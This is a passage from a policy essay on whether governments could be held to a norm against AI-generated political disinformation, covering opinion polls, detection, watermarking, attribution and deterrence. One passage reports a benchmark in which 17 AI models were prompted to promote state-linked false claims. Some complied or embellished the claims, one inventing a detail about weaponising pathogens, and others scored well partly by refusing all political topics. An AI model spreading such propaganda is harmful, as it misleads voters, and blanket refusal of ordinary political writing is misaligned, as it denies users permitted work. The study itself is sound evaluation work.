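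People are less united about particular cases. YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* reports reactions to videos that Trump had posted. Sixty-nine per cent disapproved of one that depicted the arrest and imprisonment of former president Barack Obama. Almost all Democrats disapproved of another, which featured a fighter jet, but Republicans split 43 to 42 and most often chose the word "funny" to describe it. Party loyalty seems to weaken people's commitment to the general principle, much as the prospect of saving American soldiers weakens their objection to nuclear weapons in surveys.

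The strongest reaction was to an AI image of Trump as Jesus. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of Americans reacted negatively, including 79 per cent of Republicans. Trump said he had thought the image showed him as a doctor, and the post disappeared. Few people could have mistaken it for a photograph, so they were probably offended by the sacrilege rather than by any deception. AI media seem to cause the most disgust when they break a rule much older than AI.

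Worry about deepfakes is widespread outside the United States too. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey from that summer, found that 90 per cent of respondents were concerned about them. But the survey covered several kinds of deepfake, including those that target celebrities and private individuals, and its participants came from an online recruitment site. Concern is also much milder than revulsion, since people are concerned about inflation, for example, without thinking it taboo.

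There is less evidence about what people think of their own government deceiving foreigners. In YouGov's *Policy Support*, 17 per cent of Americans supported their government endorsing candidates in foreign elections and 61 per cent opposed it, even though an endorsement is open. In three survey experiments by Levin and Musgrave (2025), Americans were more willing to support meddling in a foreign election if it had a humanitarian aim, and the effect depended heavily on whether they identified with the victims. The same researchers had earlier found that Americans usually prefer open meddling to covert meddling and oppose spreading fake news about a candidate.

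That last finding is about as close as the surveys come to the sentiment that the norm needs. That sentiment may give way when the reason for a fake seems good enough, and every government that spreads one can find a reason. In 2018 a Fox News presenter asked James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, whether the United States still interfered in other countries' elections. Woolsey mumbled and grinned, then replied that it did so "only for a very good cause".

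### Who might lead a campaign

Rosert and Sauer stress the role of "gatekeepers", the established organisations whose attention decides which issues make progress. In arms control these are mainly the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. Negotiations followed when they took up small arms, but little happened on depleted uranium, which they neglected.

The Red Cross committee has other priorities. In July 2026 it told the first full session of a new UN forum on cyber security about cyber operations that cut off power and water or disable medical facilities, and about armed groups that recruit children through messaging apps (UN, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). It asked governments to find practical ways to reduce such harm to civilians, but did not mention deepfakes or disinformation. That choice makes sense for an organisation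 that counted more than 130 armed conflicts in 2025. All the harms it listed also have the short causal chain that Keck and Sikkink describe.

Disarmament campaigners tend to see their work in the same way. In *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning in difficult times from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Hine-Wai Loose of the group Control Arms describes a moral obligation to "people who are caught up in the worst of situations". That description does not fit someone who has watched a false video about a senator.

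At the same UN session, Pakistan and Bangladesh came closer to the subject. Pakistan asked the forum to examine and seek to address the role of disinformation in starting, spreading and prolonging wars. Bangladesh expressed concern about deepfakes but made no proposal about them. Neither government asked states to promise not to use deepfakes.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held a conference on deepfakes in 2021 that drew nearly 1,000 participants. The conference report, *Deepfakes, Trust & International Security* (Anand and Bianco, 2021), warns that deepfakes could erode shared norms about truth and trust. It also describes the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when people can dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. These harms may be the most serious, but they are hard to campaign on because they affect everyone a little. The remedies it lists are systems for tracing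 where files came from, detection tools, regulation and media literacy. These would make fakes easier to handle without requiring governments to renounce anything.

Disinformation researchers are good at exposing operations, and a campaign for a norm would depend on their evidence, but they usually write for platforms, newsrooms and voters. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian come nearer to calling for restraint, but they base their advice to democracies mainly on prudence, which would not persuade a government with little credibility to lose.

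Election authorities have an obvious grievance, because foreign smears reach voters during the elections they run. But their powers stop at the border, and they depend on looking neutral, so it would be awkward for them to lead a campaign against a named government that seems to favour one party.

AI companies have more power over the tools than any of these groups. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans bind only their own customers, and companies differ widely in how strict their models are. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) took harmful claims from outlets linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments and asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting them. They phrased each request in four ways, from a plain instruction to one that cast the model as a news influencer. Another model then judged whether each reply kept the claim, made it worse, toned it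 down or dropped it.

The most resistant model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, avoided spreading the claim in 91.0 per cent of replies. The least resistant, a small model from the French company Mistral, did so in 9.3 per cent. Mistral's small models made the claims worse in more than 60 per cent of replies, in one case by inventing a detail about turning deadly pathogens into weapons. Some models scored well partly because they refused to write about politics at all. Anthropic's newer models were not always more resistant, as Claude Opus 5 went along with 13.2 per cent of requests, against about 3 per cent for its predecessor. A propagandist whom one company turns away can use another company's model. The industry has no shared standard for its own products that it could urge governments to adopt.

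### Borrowing from the stigma on sexual deepfakes

People condemn sexual deepfakes more readily than any other abuse of the technology. According to Anand and Bianco, deepfakes first appeared in 2017, when Reddit users put the faces of celebrities onto pornographic videos. The British survey team observed that ordinary people, particularly teenagers, have since become targets. These fakes fit Keck and Sikkink's description well because the victim is innocent and identifiable, the violation concerns their body, and posting the video is enough to cause the harm.

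Campaigners might be able to extend this stigma to political fakes, because new norms often grow out of accepted ones. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how the campaign against cutting girls' genitals won little support while people called the practice "female circumcision", since many societies approve of circumcising boys. The campaign gained supporters when activists renamed it "mutilation" and presented it as violence against women. Opponents of political deepfakes could similarly talk less about disinformation, which sounds like a problem for specialists, and more about stealing a person's face and voice.

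This would fit the fakes of James Talarico's former pupil and of Kirsty Coventry. In both cases, somebody used a real person without consent, and most people can see why that is wrong even if it changed no votes.

Sexual and political deepfakes are wrong for different reasons. A sexual deepfake is a violation even when labelled as fake, because the victim never agreed to appear in it, whereas a labelled political deepfake is usually satire that plenty of people enjoy. The stigma on sexual deepfakes is therefore about violating someone rather than lying, and it would extend to impersonation better than to deception in general. It would do little against an invented whistleblower, a made-up research institute or AI footage of an Iranian victory that never happened. National leaders are also less sympathetic victims than the teenagers targeted by sexual deepfakes.

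The overlap is largest when a state spreads sexual fakes of a foreign politician or journalist. People already find such fakes disgusting, so any government caught spreading them would face public revulsion, and few would want to post them from an embassy account.

### Thirteen years on killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, already have much of what opponents of synthetic disinformation lack. They launched their campaign in London in April 2013, and the coalition grew to more than 180 organisations. *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which wants a treaty, reports that by September 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate one. That month, six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN human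 rights office co-sponsored a forum in New York, and diplomats already had a draft text.

On 21 November 2026, a week-long conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but governments did not commit to making it binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the talks took place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, but the United States also wants fewer restrictions. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate".

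Rosert and Sauer had predicted trouble in 2020, arguing that the campaigners were copying the campaign against land mines even though autonomy is abstract and a mine injury is not. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* identifies another problem. Campaigners objected that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, which implies that a machine that could do so would be acceptable. Rosert and Sauer would rather argue from human dignity. Opponents of deepfakes could run into the same problem. If they object that fakes might start a war, their objection doesn't apply to a fake that might end one. They could instead object to putting words into a real person's mouth, whatever the outcome.

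The choice of forum may also have delayed the campaign by years. Opponents of land mines gave up on the same convention after one failed conference in 1996, and opponents of cluster munitions gave up on it after one attempt in 2006, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*. Both groups got their treaties elsewhere. These cases suggest that a smaller group of willing governments could start a norm against synthetic disinformation without waiting for Russia.

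Such a treaty would probably do less good than the mine ban did. Each country that gave up mines made some land safer, even if other countries refused. But the governments most likely to renounce synthetic disinformation have run few of the operations that investigators have made public, so their promise would protect few targets. The mine ban also led countries that didn't join to make excuses. A government that relied on covert fakes could avoid this by signing the treaty, continuing in secret and denying responsibility.

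## Could anyone prove that a state broke the rule?

A government that signed a ban and kept spreading fakes would have little to fear unless somebody could prove it. The accuser would have to show that the content was false and AI-made, that the people spreading it were working together, and that they were working for a state. Researchers have become good at spotting coordinated networks. They are less reliable at telling whether a given clip is AI-made, and evidence that a government gave the orders rarely becomes public.

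### Is it synthetic?

The obvious tool is a detector, a program trained on many real and fake files to recognise the traces that AI tools leave, such as faint seams around a swapped face. Detectors that do well in the laboratory do much worse outside it. In 2025 Chandra and colleagues published Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of real and fake files that people had posted online the year before, taken from 88 websites in 52 languages. When they tested the best freely available detectors on it, the usual score for telling real from fake was lower than on older test sets, by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Newer AI tools probably leave different traces, and platforms compress files on upload, which can erase them.

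Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if officials use it to screen everything and fakes are rare. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 95 per cent of fakes and 95 per cent of genuine clips, and an election authority runs 10,000 clips through it, of which 100 are fake. It will flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine clips, so about five in six of its alarms will be false. The detector is more useful on clips that people already suspect. If half of those are fake, 95 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

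In a serious case, a human expert usually also examines the material. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, examined two videos aimed at Democratic Senate candidates in October 2026. According to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), Farid judged both likely to have been generated or manipulated with AI, and called the one about Sherrod Brown of Ohio a "fairly low-tech fake". Farid was honest about his uncertainty, but a foreign ministry would find "likely" a weak basis for accusing another government of breaking a promise.

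The people shown in a fake can often expose it more reliably than software can. Haya Akbik, a former intern for Brown, told reporters that the claims attributed to her in the video were "completely made up". Her denial settles whether the video was false, but not whether anyone used AI to make it, and the rule would require proof of both. The Russian network Storm-1516 often films real actors and then uses AI to swap their faces. A government caught with one of these videos could insist that the actor was a lookalike, much as Germany insisted in 1915 that a cylinder was not a projectile.

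Watermarks avoid some of this guesswork. An AI company can hide a pattern in everything its model produces, for example in tiny changes to the pixels, and later detect it with software. Finding the pattern is strong evidence that the file came from that company's model, but its absence means very little, because genuine footage and fakes from many other models have no watermark.

Provenance data, the signed record of a file's origin and edits, is more useful for defending genuine material. A camera or editing program writes the record and signs it with a cryptographic key, so anyone can check whether somebody has since altered the file or the record. The most widely used open standard is C2PA, marketed as "Content Credentials". If Ukraine's presidential office signed every speech, a viewer could notice that a fake surrender video had no signature. But a screenshot or a careless upload removes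 the record, and a signature doesn't show that the scene in front of the camera was real, so the staged clip of "Ukrainian soldiers" shooting at a woman and child could have had valid credentials.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave the largest gap in watermarking. Users can often delete the step that adds a watermark, or retrain the model until it stops adding one. The operators of the largely autonomous Chinese and Iranian campaigns that the New York Times described had already switched off their models' safeguards, so they would be unlikely to leave a watermark on. Watermarks therefore catch careless users of commercial products. These include some professional propagandists, but would include fewer if a treaty gave governments more reason to hide their involvement.

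### Is it organised?

The smear of James Talarico in Texas is a good example of how researchers recognise a network. On 20 October 2026 somebody posted two videos on X from an account about a month old with few followers. The profile gave a location in the United States, but X publicly warned that the user might be connecting through a proxy, which can disguise where someone is. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately.

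About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), researchers said all three had previously promoted Storm-1516 stories, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Other accounts then pasted the new posts into replies to politicians and journalists.

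Each of these signs could be innocent, since many people open new accounts, hide their location or take money to promote things. Together, though, they are hard to explain except as an operation. Linvill also found that accounts sharing the new videos had shared earlier Storm-1516 material.

But some signs are easier to fake than others. An influencer who takes paid partnerships might take them from anybody, so a rival service that wanted Russia to get the blame could hire the same person and copy the same style of video. It would have more trouble getting the accounts that post first, which the operators presumably control themselves, so overlap among those accounts is better evidence than overlap among the influencers.

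Companies can see much more than outside researchers. A social media platform holds login times, internet addresses and sometimes payment details. An AI company also holds whatever the operators typed. In one case described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins on several platforms and to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

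These logs are incomplete, however. OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators seldom use only one platform and don't always use only one AI model. The Russian network described in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) used other companies' tools to make its videos. Investigators would have to combine records from several competing companies to see a whole operation, and if the operators run a model on their own machines, there may be no company records at all.

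### Is a state behind it?

Attribution means establishing, with stated evidence and confidence, which state is behind an act. Some of the evidence is technical, and it can be slight. One Spanish-language post on X targeted two politicians from Germany's Free Democratic Party (FDP) but abbreviated the party's name as "SvDP", which fits its Russian name. *Fact check*, an article on disinformation aimed at German elections, treats this as evidence that Russian speakers wrote some of the posts in a campaign called Matryoshka, but notes that no definitive link to the Russian state had emerged. Millions of Russian speakers don't work for the Kremlin, and anyone who wanted to frame Russia could use the same abbreviation on purpose.

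Financial evidence is stronger because it shows who paid the operators. The US Treasury's finding that the GRU, Russian military intelligence, had paid the think tank linked to Storm-1516 tied the network to the Russian state more firmly than any analysis of the videos could. Intercepted messages and human sources are probably better still, but a spy agency that publishes what it learns from them may lose access to them.

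Governments have faced this problem with cyberattacks, where investigators at least have malicious code to study. In January 2022 the GRU attacked Ukrainian government computers with software called WhisperGate. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) traces how researchers at Microsoft, ESET and CrowdStrike, who use different names for the same hackers, changed their attributions before the evidence eventually pointed to GRU Unit 29155. Public attribution can take far longer. Hackers sabotaged the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, and France publicly blamed a GRU unit only in 2025, according to the UK government's *Profile* of the service.

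Proxies raise a legal difficulty even when the facts are clear. A state is responsible for what its own officers do, so Russia would be responsible for a video made by GRU staff. International law attributes the conduct of a private group, such as a contractor, to a state if the state instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. The International Court of Justice set a high bar for control in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court found that the United States had financed, trained, armed and equipped the contras, but that it would have been responsible for their abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

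The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court kept its own stricter test in 2007. According to Baade (2018), in *Fake News and International Law*, heavy funding alone is still not enough to make a state responsible. Baade concludes that a court could seldom attribute false news from the Russian channel RT and the news agency Sputnik to Russia, because they are separate legal entities, even though the government provides most of their money. A state also becomes responsible if it adopts somebody's conduct as its own. President Putin gave medals to 300 journalists, including RT's editor-in-chief, for covering the Crimean conflict, but Baade thinks congratulations don't amount to adoption.

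Under this standard, funding Storm-1516 would not be enough to make Russia legally responsible for the Talarico video. An accuser would need to show something closer to an order for that video, or that GRU officers were running the operation day to day. Diplomats can and do use a lower standard.

### Twenty-eight months on Storm-1516

The attribution of this network is the best example of one that was completed. The network had been active since at least August 2023, and analysts at the French agency VIGINUM began documenting it late that year. They published their findings on 6 May 2025. The French Foreign Ministry published *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) the same day. The ministry firmly blamed Russian actors, but used the word "reportedly" when describing the network's connections.

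Germany was the target of a disinformation campaign before it elected a new parliament on 23 February 2025. Two days before the vote, the government was already relaying what its security agencies had found about the campaign. It formally accused Russia on 12 December, when the Foreign Ministry summoned the Russian ambassador, according to Connor's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks* (2025). A spokesman said the government could now "state definitively" that Russia was responsible (Euronews, 2025). The services had found deepfake images, sham news websites and invented witnesses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025).

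The finding came more than nine months after the vote it concerned and twenty-eight months after the network's first known activity. The services told the public how confident they were but much less about how they knew. StratPost's *Berlin Accuses Russia of Cyberattack, Election Meddling* quotes the claim of "reliable information" that GRU-backed organisations were behind the operation. GRU backing is enough to justify summoning an ambassador but might not satisfy the judges in the Nicaragua case. Russia dismissed the charges as "absurd" and "baseless", according to NDTV's *Germany Accuses Russia Of Cyberattack On Air Safety, Election Interference* (2025).

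This slow work makes quick attributions possible. Graphika connected the Talarico video to Storm-1516 within a day because researchers already knew the network's accounts and habits, and governments had connected the network to the GRU. Investigators would have to repeat the whole process for an operation by an unfamiliar group.

### Nothing to count and nothing to test

Chemical weapons inspectors can count a declared stockpile and watch it being destroyed. Investigators of a fake video can't do the same with AI models, because anyone can copy a model in minutes and keep the copy on a hard drive. Inspectors who carried out a challenge inspection of a troll farm would find laptops and ordinary office space.

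A video file contains much less physical evidence of what happened than a soil sample does. A copy downloaded in Texas is the same whether the original came from St Petersburg or from a teenager at home, and the records that would settle where it came from are on somebody else's servers. OpenAI can read those records, but it gives outsiders only a summary, partly because the logs are private and partly because a full account would show future operators what to avoid.

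Intelligence agencies publish even less. The US assessment of foreign meddling in the 2024 election was complete in 2025, but in September 2026 *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) still had to rely on anonymous sources to describe the assessment. The agencies had released public versions of their assessments after the 2020 and 2022 elections.

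The difference is smaller when it comes to naming a culprit. Chemical inspectors can also take years to name one, and Russia rejects their findings. Investigators of disinformation could also expect hackers to target them. In 2018 GRU hackers targeted, or planned to target, the chemical inspectorate and a Swiss laboratory while both were helping to investigate the Salisbury poisoning, according to the UK government.

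### Most propaganda has to be seen

However, an influence operation, unlike a hidden stockpile of sarin, needs an audience. The operators can hide their names and payments, but they have to put the fake where thousands of strangers, including researchers, will see it. They also tend to reuse accounts and methods that have worked. Linvill told NPR that the operators behind the Texas video had used the same methods in half a dozen European countries in the previous six months, while researchers followed along. OpenAI said it had uncovered 30 covert operations in two and a half years.

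Many exposures come within days or weeks, which would have seemed remarkably transparent to anyone trying to verify the Geneva Protocol. But quick exposure shouldn't be relied on too heavily, because some operations last much longer. The Iranian group that invented Western journalists placed its earliest known article in July 2025 and was still publishing in October 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post. Also, the fakes that might do the most damage, such as a cloned voice on a call to one minister, need to reach only one person.

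Investigators also often expose a campaign without tracing it to a government. OpenAI judged that Stop News looked like the work of a marketing company in Russia, but that does not identify the client. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) counted 102 reported cases in which somebody used generative AI to influence or interfere with an election in 2023 or 2024. They affected 41 elections, 27 per cent of those held. The Centre could not attribute most of the campaigns to a specific actor.

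Under a ban on synthetic disinformation, the few capable investigators would therefore repeatedly catch states that often broke the rule in recognisable ways, but they might never catch a careful state that worked through hired intermediaries.

### Who is watching

The United States used to do much of this work, but within a year it dismantled most of the offices responsible. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the FBI to disband its Foreign Influence Task Force, partly to "end risks of further weaponization". The government also put on leave the staff who worked on foreign disinformation at CISA, the agency that helps protect elections, according to Michigan Public (2025). The State Department's office closed in April, Defense One (2025) reported.

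In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, broke up the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The German Marshall Fund's *What Just Happened* called it the last federal body dedicated to tracking such campaigns. American officials also ended a joint effort with European governments. James Rubin, who had led the State Department centre that ran it, called this a "unilateral act of disarmament", according to The Independent.

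Supporters of the closures believed that these offices had unfairly targeted conservative Americans. The effect of the closures was visible in 2026. In October 2024, American agencies had publicly blamed Russia for a fake video of torn-up Trump ballots a day after it spread. In 2026, CISA did not respond when reporters asked about the Talarico and Brown videos. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that found the agency largely absent from the midterms. On the eve of the vote, the commentator Shalev could find no statement from CISA, the FBI or the director of national intelligence that named Russia (*Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, 2026).

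However, in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military cyber and intelligence agencies to give priority to defending the election (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*). Military agencies may well detect foreign operations, but they have less practice telling voters about them.

Europe has kept its monitoring teams. France has VIGINUM, and the EU's diplomatic service has had a team working on Russian disinformation since 2015. University researchers, specialist firms such as Graphika and Alethea, and the threat teams at AI and social media companies do much of the remaining work. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) presents the companies as some reassurance because they can limit the damage "should they choose", but a norm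 would need observers who are obliged to act.

### Accusers with something to gain

Nearly everyone who does this work has a stake in the result. Governments mostly accuse their adversaries. Threat intelligence firms sell protection against the threats they discover. An AI company has reason to look vigilant, and perhaps also to conclude that its product didn't help the culprits very much. The findings may still be right, but the accused can easily dismiss them as biased. Findings that go against the accuser's interests are more persuasive, so Anthropic's report on officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner, is more convincing than another report on Iran would be.

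The classified briefing on the 2026 midterms reached the public in a way that made it easy to doubt. Two Democratic members of Congress, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, described it to reporters. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) relays their account that Russia was trying to discredit candidates for Congress. Their account was probably accurate, and it included a point that was inconvenient for Democrats, that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. But a Republican voter who heard from two Democrats, two weeks before an election, that Russia was "going after Democrats" had no document to check the claim against.

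Any norm would tempt leaders to make false or inflated accusations, because an accusation would be more useful if foreign fakes were considered more shameful. In a televised address in July 2026, President Trump warned of foreign threats to U.S. elections and alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 vote. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, the Chinese actions he cited involved the legal acquisition of voter rolls. He didn't raise the matter publicly when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. By October, senior Democrats were preparing for the possibility that Trump would allege foreign interference to discredit results he disliked, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026). They wanted intelligence officials to be reachable at once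 if he did.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help guilty people, who can dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". Talarico's spokesperson complained of "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories". That description was fair, but a candidate with a real scandal could say the same thing.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured the dividend with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real political scandals or watched video of them, then read a response that the researchers had invented for the politician. Politicians who falsely claimed that a story was misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing or apologised. This worked when people had only read about the scandal, and mostly failed when they had seen video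 of it. People trusted video at least when the researchers ran the experiments, but better fakes may weaken that trust.

The evidence against a state accused of breaking the norm would usually be bank transfers, chat logs, leaked contracts and an intelligence summary rather than video. AI models can easily imitate all of these records, and Russian operators have already forged them in other people's names. The accused state's foreign ministry could call the whole file a fabrication, and the public would have no easy way to tell whether that was true.

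## Would fear of retaliation restrain states, and what would tempt them to cheat?

A state that expects to get away with most of its fakes may still keep a promise not to use them if getting caught once would do it enough harm. In Europe during the Second World War, a state that used gas could expect to be gassed in return. Fear of retaliation could restrain synthetic disinformation only if each government believed that a rival's fakes could hurt it badly, and governments differ a good deal in how much reason they have to believe this.

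### Open societies and closed ones

The usual view is that democracies have more to lose. Democracy Digest's *Liberal democracies particularly vulnerable to information warfare* quotes the security analyst Herb Lin, who argues that their commitment to free speech leaves them with "fewer and more porous defenses". Lin adds that non-democracies would not stop their campaigns if democracies ran campaigns against them. Democracy Digest also summarises research suggesting that flooding public debate with falsehoods damages democracies in a way that it doesn't damage autocracies, because it confuses people about who the political actors are and who is allied with whom. Voters need to know this to take part in politics, though an autocrat may prefer that citizens not know it.

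Closed societies are vulnerable too. In 2017 several Gulf states began a confrontation with Qatar after hackers spread fake quotations from its emir, according to a 2023 policy brief by Byman and colleagues. An article in Just Security, an online journal on national security, argues that authoritarian governments need to control what their citizens hear to survive, and that their harsh reactions to even small breaches are a sign of deep anxiety. But accurate foreign reporting breaches that control just as effectively as a fake does. Such a government might gladly give up deepfakes in exchange for an end to foreign news broadcasts, but democracies would refuse that trade.

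State control of the media can even help a forger. On 5 June 2023 hackers took over television and radio stations in Russian regions near Ukraine and broadcast a fake speech by President Putin. The speech announced a Ukrainian invasion, martial law and the evacuation of three border regions, according to DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023). It also declared "full mobilization" across the country. The International Press Institute's *Fake Putin speech broadcasted by radio in regions near Ukraine* lists the source of the attack as unknown. The Kremlin had to confirm the hack. Russians are used to getting orders from official channels, so the fake speech carried more authority there than it would have from any Telegram account.

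Autocrats are probably most vulnerable to fakes aimed at a very small audience. Byman and colleagues cite an argument by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace that autocratic regimes lack honest feedback and could end up in an "AI-fueled spiral of delusion", which a rival could feed. A leader who already suspects the generals might purge them because of one planted recording. The leader would also want to keep the matter quiet, so outsiders would have no chance to debunk the recording.

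Open and closed societies are therefore vulnerable to each other's fakes, but unequally. Democracies mostly fear fakes that reach millions of voters, while a closed state has more reason to fear fakes that reach its leader.

### Rich targets and poor ones

Poor countries can make deepfakes because the tools are cheap, but they have more trouble checking whether a recording is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan's war that draws on social media comments, examines both actual deepfakes and recordings that people merely alleged to be deepfakes. It argues that false allegations do separate damage by teaching people to reject genuine evidence. The study warns that comments are an imperfect guide to what people believe.

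Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, count six outside states involved in Sudan's war. A Sudanese faction could hardly do comparable harm to the public of a distant, richer country backing its enemies, even with a perfect fake, because few people there follow the war closely enough to care. Ethiopians in the 1930s likewise had no way to make Italians suffer what they themselves were suffering.

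Rich countries have other things to lose, such as financial markets that react to a rumour within minutes. That makes them worry about fakes in general, but gives them little reason not to use fakes against poor countries.

### Peace and war

War makes fakes more useful and weakens the threat of retaliation. A false order that misleads a brigade for an hour may decide a battle, while a smear in peacetime works slowly if it works at all. A government whose cities are already under missile attack also has little reason to fear a fake video in retaliation.

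Nuclear-armed India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. During the fighting, thousands of Indian accounts shared an AI-made video that showed Pakistan's military spokesman, General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Nighat Dad, founder of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, said the lip movements were nearly perfect and only the dialect and some mispronounced Urdu gave the video away, according to RNZ (2025). Indian television channels reported a successful strike on a Pakistani nuclear base. The pictures with such reports came from unrelated conflicts, including the war in Gaza, according to South Asian Voices. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) found false claims about the clashes with millions of views on X.

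Fakes also targeted India. That November, hours after an Indian pilot died in a crash at the Dubai Air Show, a deepfake showed India's air chief berating the government over its home-built jets. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* linked it and many similar clips to a coordinated campaign against India that had run since the conflict. A later review, the Digital Rights Foundation's *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026), concluded that disinformation had made life harder for people in both countries.

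Mutual vulnerability did not stop people on both sides from spreading fakes, but this is weaker evidence about governments, because excited citizens and television producers don't have to weigh what the other state might do next. A norm between the two governments would not have bound these people, though it might have given officials a reason to correct the fakes faster.

### Dangers that all governments share

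Every army relies on soldiers who obey a voice or a face they recognise. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an experiment in which people could no longer reliably tell real images, audio and video from fakes made with public tools. Officers may do little better. Biometric Update relays a worrying account of a NATO experiment that asked some officers to spot AI fakes, but the account comes from Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection.

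Warning soldiers about fakes may lead them to ignore a genuine order. Byman and colleagues mention Gabon, where a stiff, expressionless video address by the president led critics to question his fitness to rule, and the military attempted a coup. The video may have been a deepfake, or the president may have been ill, and the uncertainty alone may have been enough to prompt the attempt. No government, open or closed, would want its officers to be unsure whether a message from their leaders is real.

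This danger is gravest when it involves nuclear weapons. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes a near miss in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. American and Russian forces can still launch on warning, before any enemy missile lands, which leaves a leader only minutes to decide. In those minutes American officials would compare satellite data with other information, including foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media. A deepfake could corrupt that information, and the president could order a launch without consulting anyone.

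A president probably wouldn't start a nuclear war over a video if radar showed no attack. In Dumbacher's more plausible cases, a leader who has just seen a convincing fake might misread a real event, mistaking a Russian missile test for the start of an attack or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an American ally. A phone call is the obvious remedy, but Dumbacher writes that Washington has a hotline to Moscow and none to Beijing. A hotline also works only if both sides trust the voice they hear, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* (2025) lists AI impersonation among the threats to these lines. Somebody has already cloned the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to try to get information out of other officials. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* cites the incident in arguing for international rules.

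Governments also share a fear of market panics. A fake of a central banker or a failing bank's chairman could start a run, and losses would spread to investors in other countries, possibly including the one that made the fake. Based on scenarios for the financial sector, the Carnegie Endowment expects publicly broadcast fakes to do most harm when they amplify bad news that people already believe. It also warns about fakes sent privately to a few people, such as a cloned voice on the telephone. This danger is less evenly spread than the nuclear one. China is exposed to panics abroad because it trades with almost every country, whereas a heavily sanctioned country might welcome them.

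Governments don't always avoid a shared danger, because they may want to frighten the other side. In October 2022 Russia was trying to pull 20,000 to 30,000 troops back across the Dnipro River from Kherson and risked losing them. That autumn, Moscow claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, summarises the analyst Polina Sinovets's argument that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to spread this story, both to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance and to scare Ukraine and its allies into holding back. If Sinovets is right, the Kremlin recognised the risk of escalation and deliberately used it.

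### What would tempt them

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a technical review, notes that making a fake costs less than thoroughly authenticating a recording. An attacker may spend an afternoon on a clip that keeps the victim's analysts, journalists and diplomats busy for a week.

Secrecy lowers the expected penalty further. If a contractor made the video, the government that paid for it can say the contractor acted alone. Its officials may not know exactly what the contractor did, which would make their denials more convincing.

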